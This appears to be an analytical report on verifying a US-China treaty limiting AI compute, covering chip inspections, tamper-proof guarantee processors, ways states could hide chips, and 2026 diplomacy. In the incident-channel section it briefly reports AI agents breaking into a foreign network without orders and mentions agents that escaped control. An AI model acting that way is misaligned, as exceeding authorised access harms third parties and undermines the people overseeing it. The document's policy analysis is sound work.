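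| Data centers and electricity | Satellite images, grid records, visits | Chips inside an ordinary industrial site | Months during construction, little afterwards |
| Large training runs | Records that the chips produce | Runs on unregistered chips | Weeks or months |
| Use of inference compute | Records of which models ran, and how much | What the work was for | Minutes, or none |

New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, shows how two states can limit their weapons and check each other's compliance. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each missile had an identifying number, and the two governments exchanged lists of their forces twice a year. Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors could pick a missile and count the warheads on it.

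There are millions of AI chips, but random inspection works almost as well for a large stock as for a small one. If a state has tampered with 1% of a million registered chips, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. If it has tampered with only 0.1%, or 1,000 chips, the chance falls to 26%. Random inspections can therefore catch cheating on the scale needed for a huge training run, but they would probably miss a small operation.

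Unregistered chips are harder to deal with than tampered ones. An AI chip fits in a suitcase, so it is easier to hide than a missile, which needs a silo, a submarine or a large truck. Aarne and Petrie expect a first census to find most existing chips fairly easily, because a few companies hold nearly all of them and keep records for export controls. Smuggled chips would be the main exception. Estimates of how many reached China through 2025 differ by more than a million H100-equivalents, so American officials would have trouble deciding whether a Chinese declaration was complete. But no country can yet make the most advanced chips entirely on its own, which gives inspectors an advantage they never had with missiles.

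New START also shows how easily inspections can stop for reasons unrelated to their technical quality. The United States and Russia suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia then suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

### Guarantees inside the chip

Visits can show where a chip is, but not what it has been computing. To solve this, Aarne and Petrie propose a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or flexHEG. A second, much smaller processor would sit next to the AI chip inside a sealed case that disabled the device if anyone tried to open it. This guarantee processor would monitor the AI chip and sign statements about what the chip had done, for example that it had not taken part in any training run above the agreed size. A foreign government could check the signature without seeing the model or its data.

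Both governments would have to trust the guarantee processor. China might suspect a hidden flaw in an American design, and Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. The two governments could design the device together and justify every choice. They could also put two processors in each device, one from each side, and have the device lock if their results ever differ. Redundant parts would raise the cost overhead, perhaps from 5% to 10%.

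Inspectors would also have to watch the factories that made the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in every thousand finished devices. If a saboteur had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, these tests would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be under 10%, so they also want cameras, resident inspectors and separate testing laboratories.

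Such devices could only report what they did, or they could refuse to break certain rules. If they enforced rules, every major state might have to sign each change to the rules, and each version might expire after about three months. No government could then leave the agreement overnight. But if one state secretly learned to unlock its own chips, it could race ahead while its rival's chips still obeyed the rules. Aarne and Petrie therefore think devices that only report would probably make the agreement more stable, because a state that caught its rival cheating could respond immediately.

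Guarantee processors are still a proposal, and their proponents call the larger agreements that the processors might support radical and speculative. Chips already in use are another obstacle. If the world's stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year and every new chip had a guarantee processor, older chips would make up only about 15% of the total after two years. But those older chips would still be equivalent to about 15 million H100s, enough to run more than ten million AI workers. Inspectors would have to recall them, convert them, or monitor them by other means.

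### What a state could hide, and for how long

Suppose a state hides 100,000 H100s. The chips could run roughly 90,000 to 900,000 AI workers on long tasks. With servers and cooling, they would need about 140 megawatts, more electricity than 100,000 American homes use on average. A new building that used that much power would attract attention, but a state could put the chips at an aluminum smelter, which may use several times as much.

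Intelligence agencies would look for this kind of conversion. Aarne and Petrie also expect them to watch for front companies and AI researchers whose behavior suddenly changes. They concede that nobody could prove that a rival had no secret data center, but claim that inspectors and spies could keep the number of missing chips too small to matter much.

How small a hidden site must be for the treaty to tolerate it depends on what the treaty forbids. If a banned training run would take 100,000 chips 150 days, a hidden site with 50,000 chips could finish it in 300 days, and one with 10,000 would need about four years with today's algorithms. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a state with the smaller site could wait two years and then finish the run in less than six months. Its rival would have about two and a half years to find the site. That is a long time for an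 intelligence agency to search, but it may be too short for the two governments to also agree on a response.

A state could also report that some chips were lost in a fire or a shipping accident. The report might be true, and an accusation of cheating could wreck the treaty. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing chips that stop working unless someone renews their license, so the other side could make sure missing chips were useless.

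Open cheating would give less warning but less of an initial advantage. A state that expelled inspectors and expanded its stock of chips at the recent world growth rate would have about 8% more after a month and 61% more after six months. Its rival could respond within days. An agreement to limit the size of AI workforces could therefore work fairly well even if nobody could physically stop a state from leaving it.

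### Why use is harder to check than size

A treaty might also limit what AI workers do, for example by banning attacks on nuclear command systems or forbidding AI to start a military operation. Such limits are harder to check because the same work can serve opposite purposes. An AI worker that searches for flaws in power station software does almost the same thing whether its owner wants to fix them or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie note that the harm often lies in what people do with a result, which the chip can't detect. A chip in a drone might not be able to detect that it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying packages or bombs.

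Inspectors could learn more by reading what the AI workers wrote, but few governments would allow it. The records might contain war plans or a list of weaknesses in the country's own networks, while counting chips reveals much less. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work on arms control Aarne and Petrie cite, call this the trade-off between transparency and security, since information that reassures the other side may also help it attack.

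A forbidden use may also need very few chips. An American government with 10 million AI workers could assign 1% of them to break into Chinese networks, giving it 100,000 full-time hackers without changing its chip count or electricity use. It could return them to other work before an inspector arrived. Stealing a powerful model might require tampering with only one device, which random inspections would almost certainly miss.

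Chip-level records could show that a civilian data center had run only approved models with their safeguards in place. A treaty could then allow each country a limited number of unmonitored chips for secret military work. Each side would know roughly how many secret AI workers the other had, though not what they were doing.

The nuclear powers ran into the same difficulty. New START limited how many warheads each side deployed, but not where it aimed them. In January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin promised to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries. The promise was a useful sign of goodwill, but military planners could not rely on it because neither government could check it and either could have reversed it within minutes.

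### Where the diplomacy stands

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports that the two governments held the first AI dialogue within their trade talks in September 2026. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. This arrangement may help the two sides trade AI concessions for economic ones, but neither man runs his country's armed forces.

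Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to hold another round of talks by November, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), but China's foreign ministry still called the talks the China-US AI Dialogue. The American wording could cause confusion in a treaty, because a limit on superintelligence would be quite different from a limit on all AI.

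An incident channel would be most useful if AI agents broke into a foreign network without orders, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a hotline could help, but that it was unclear how either government would convince the other that such a break-in was not deliberate. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked who would staff each end and whether an "incident" included a stolen model or a market crash. The Straits Times reports both views.

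Washington and Moscow provided a good precedent when they set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. A similar agreement on AI could require each government to report agents that had escaped control, shut them down and hand over the technical evidence. Signed records from the chips would make a denial more believable, since they could show which company's model had run and when.

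In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. The governments have yet to define a major military action or say how much human involvement they want. The agreement limits use, and for now it is more like the 1994 promise about missile targets than New START.

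China's account of the Shenzhen meeting also included a promise of an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". But three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centers, closing a gap that Congress had left. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. The United States is therefore negotiating with China while trying to stay ahead of it, which is close to what Amodei recommended.

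The next round of the dialogue was due on November 27, according to UDN. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared testing methods would be a modest start on verification, because inspectors can't enforce a capability threshold until both governments measure capability the same way. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

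Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps to slow AI development, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

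The proposal is hard to reconcile with the goal of a 12-to-24-month lead. If only American companies slowed down, they would use up their lead. If they refused to slow down until China did, a slowdown would require verification that neither country has. Embedded evaluators could gain useful experience in checking what a laboratory is training. But Beijing would be unlikely to rely on evaluators chosen by American companies unless its own experts could take part, and Washington would want the same access to laboratories in China.
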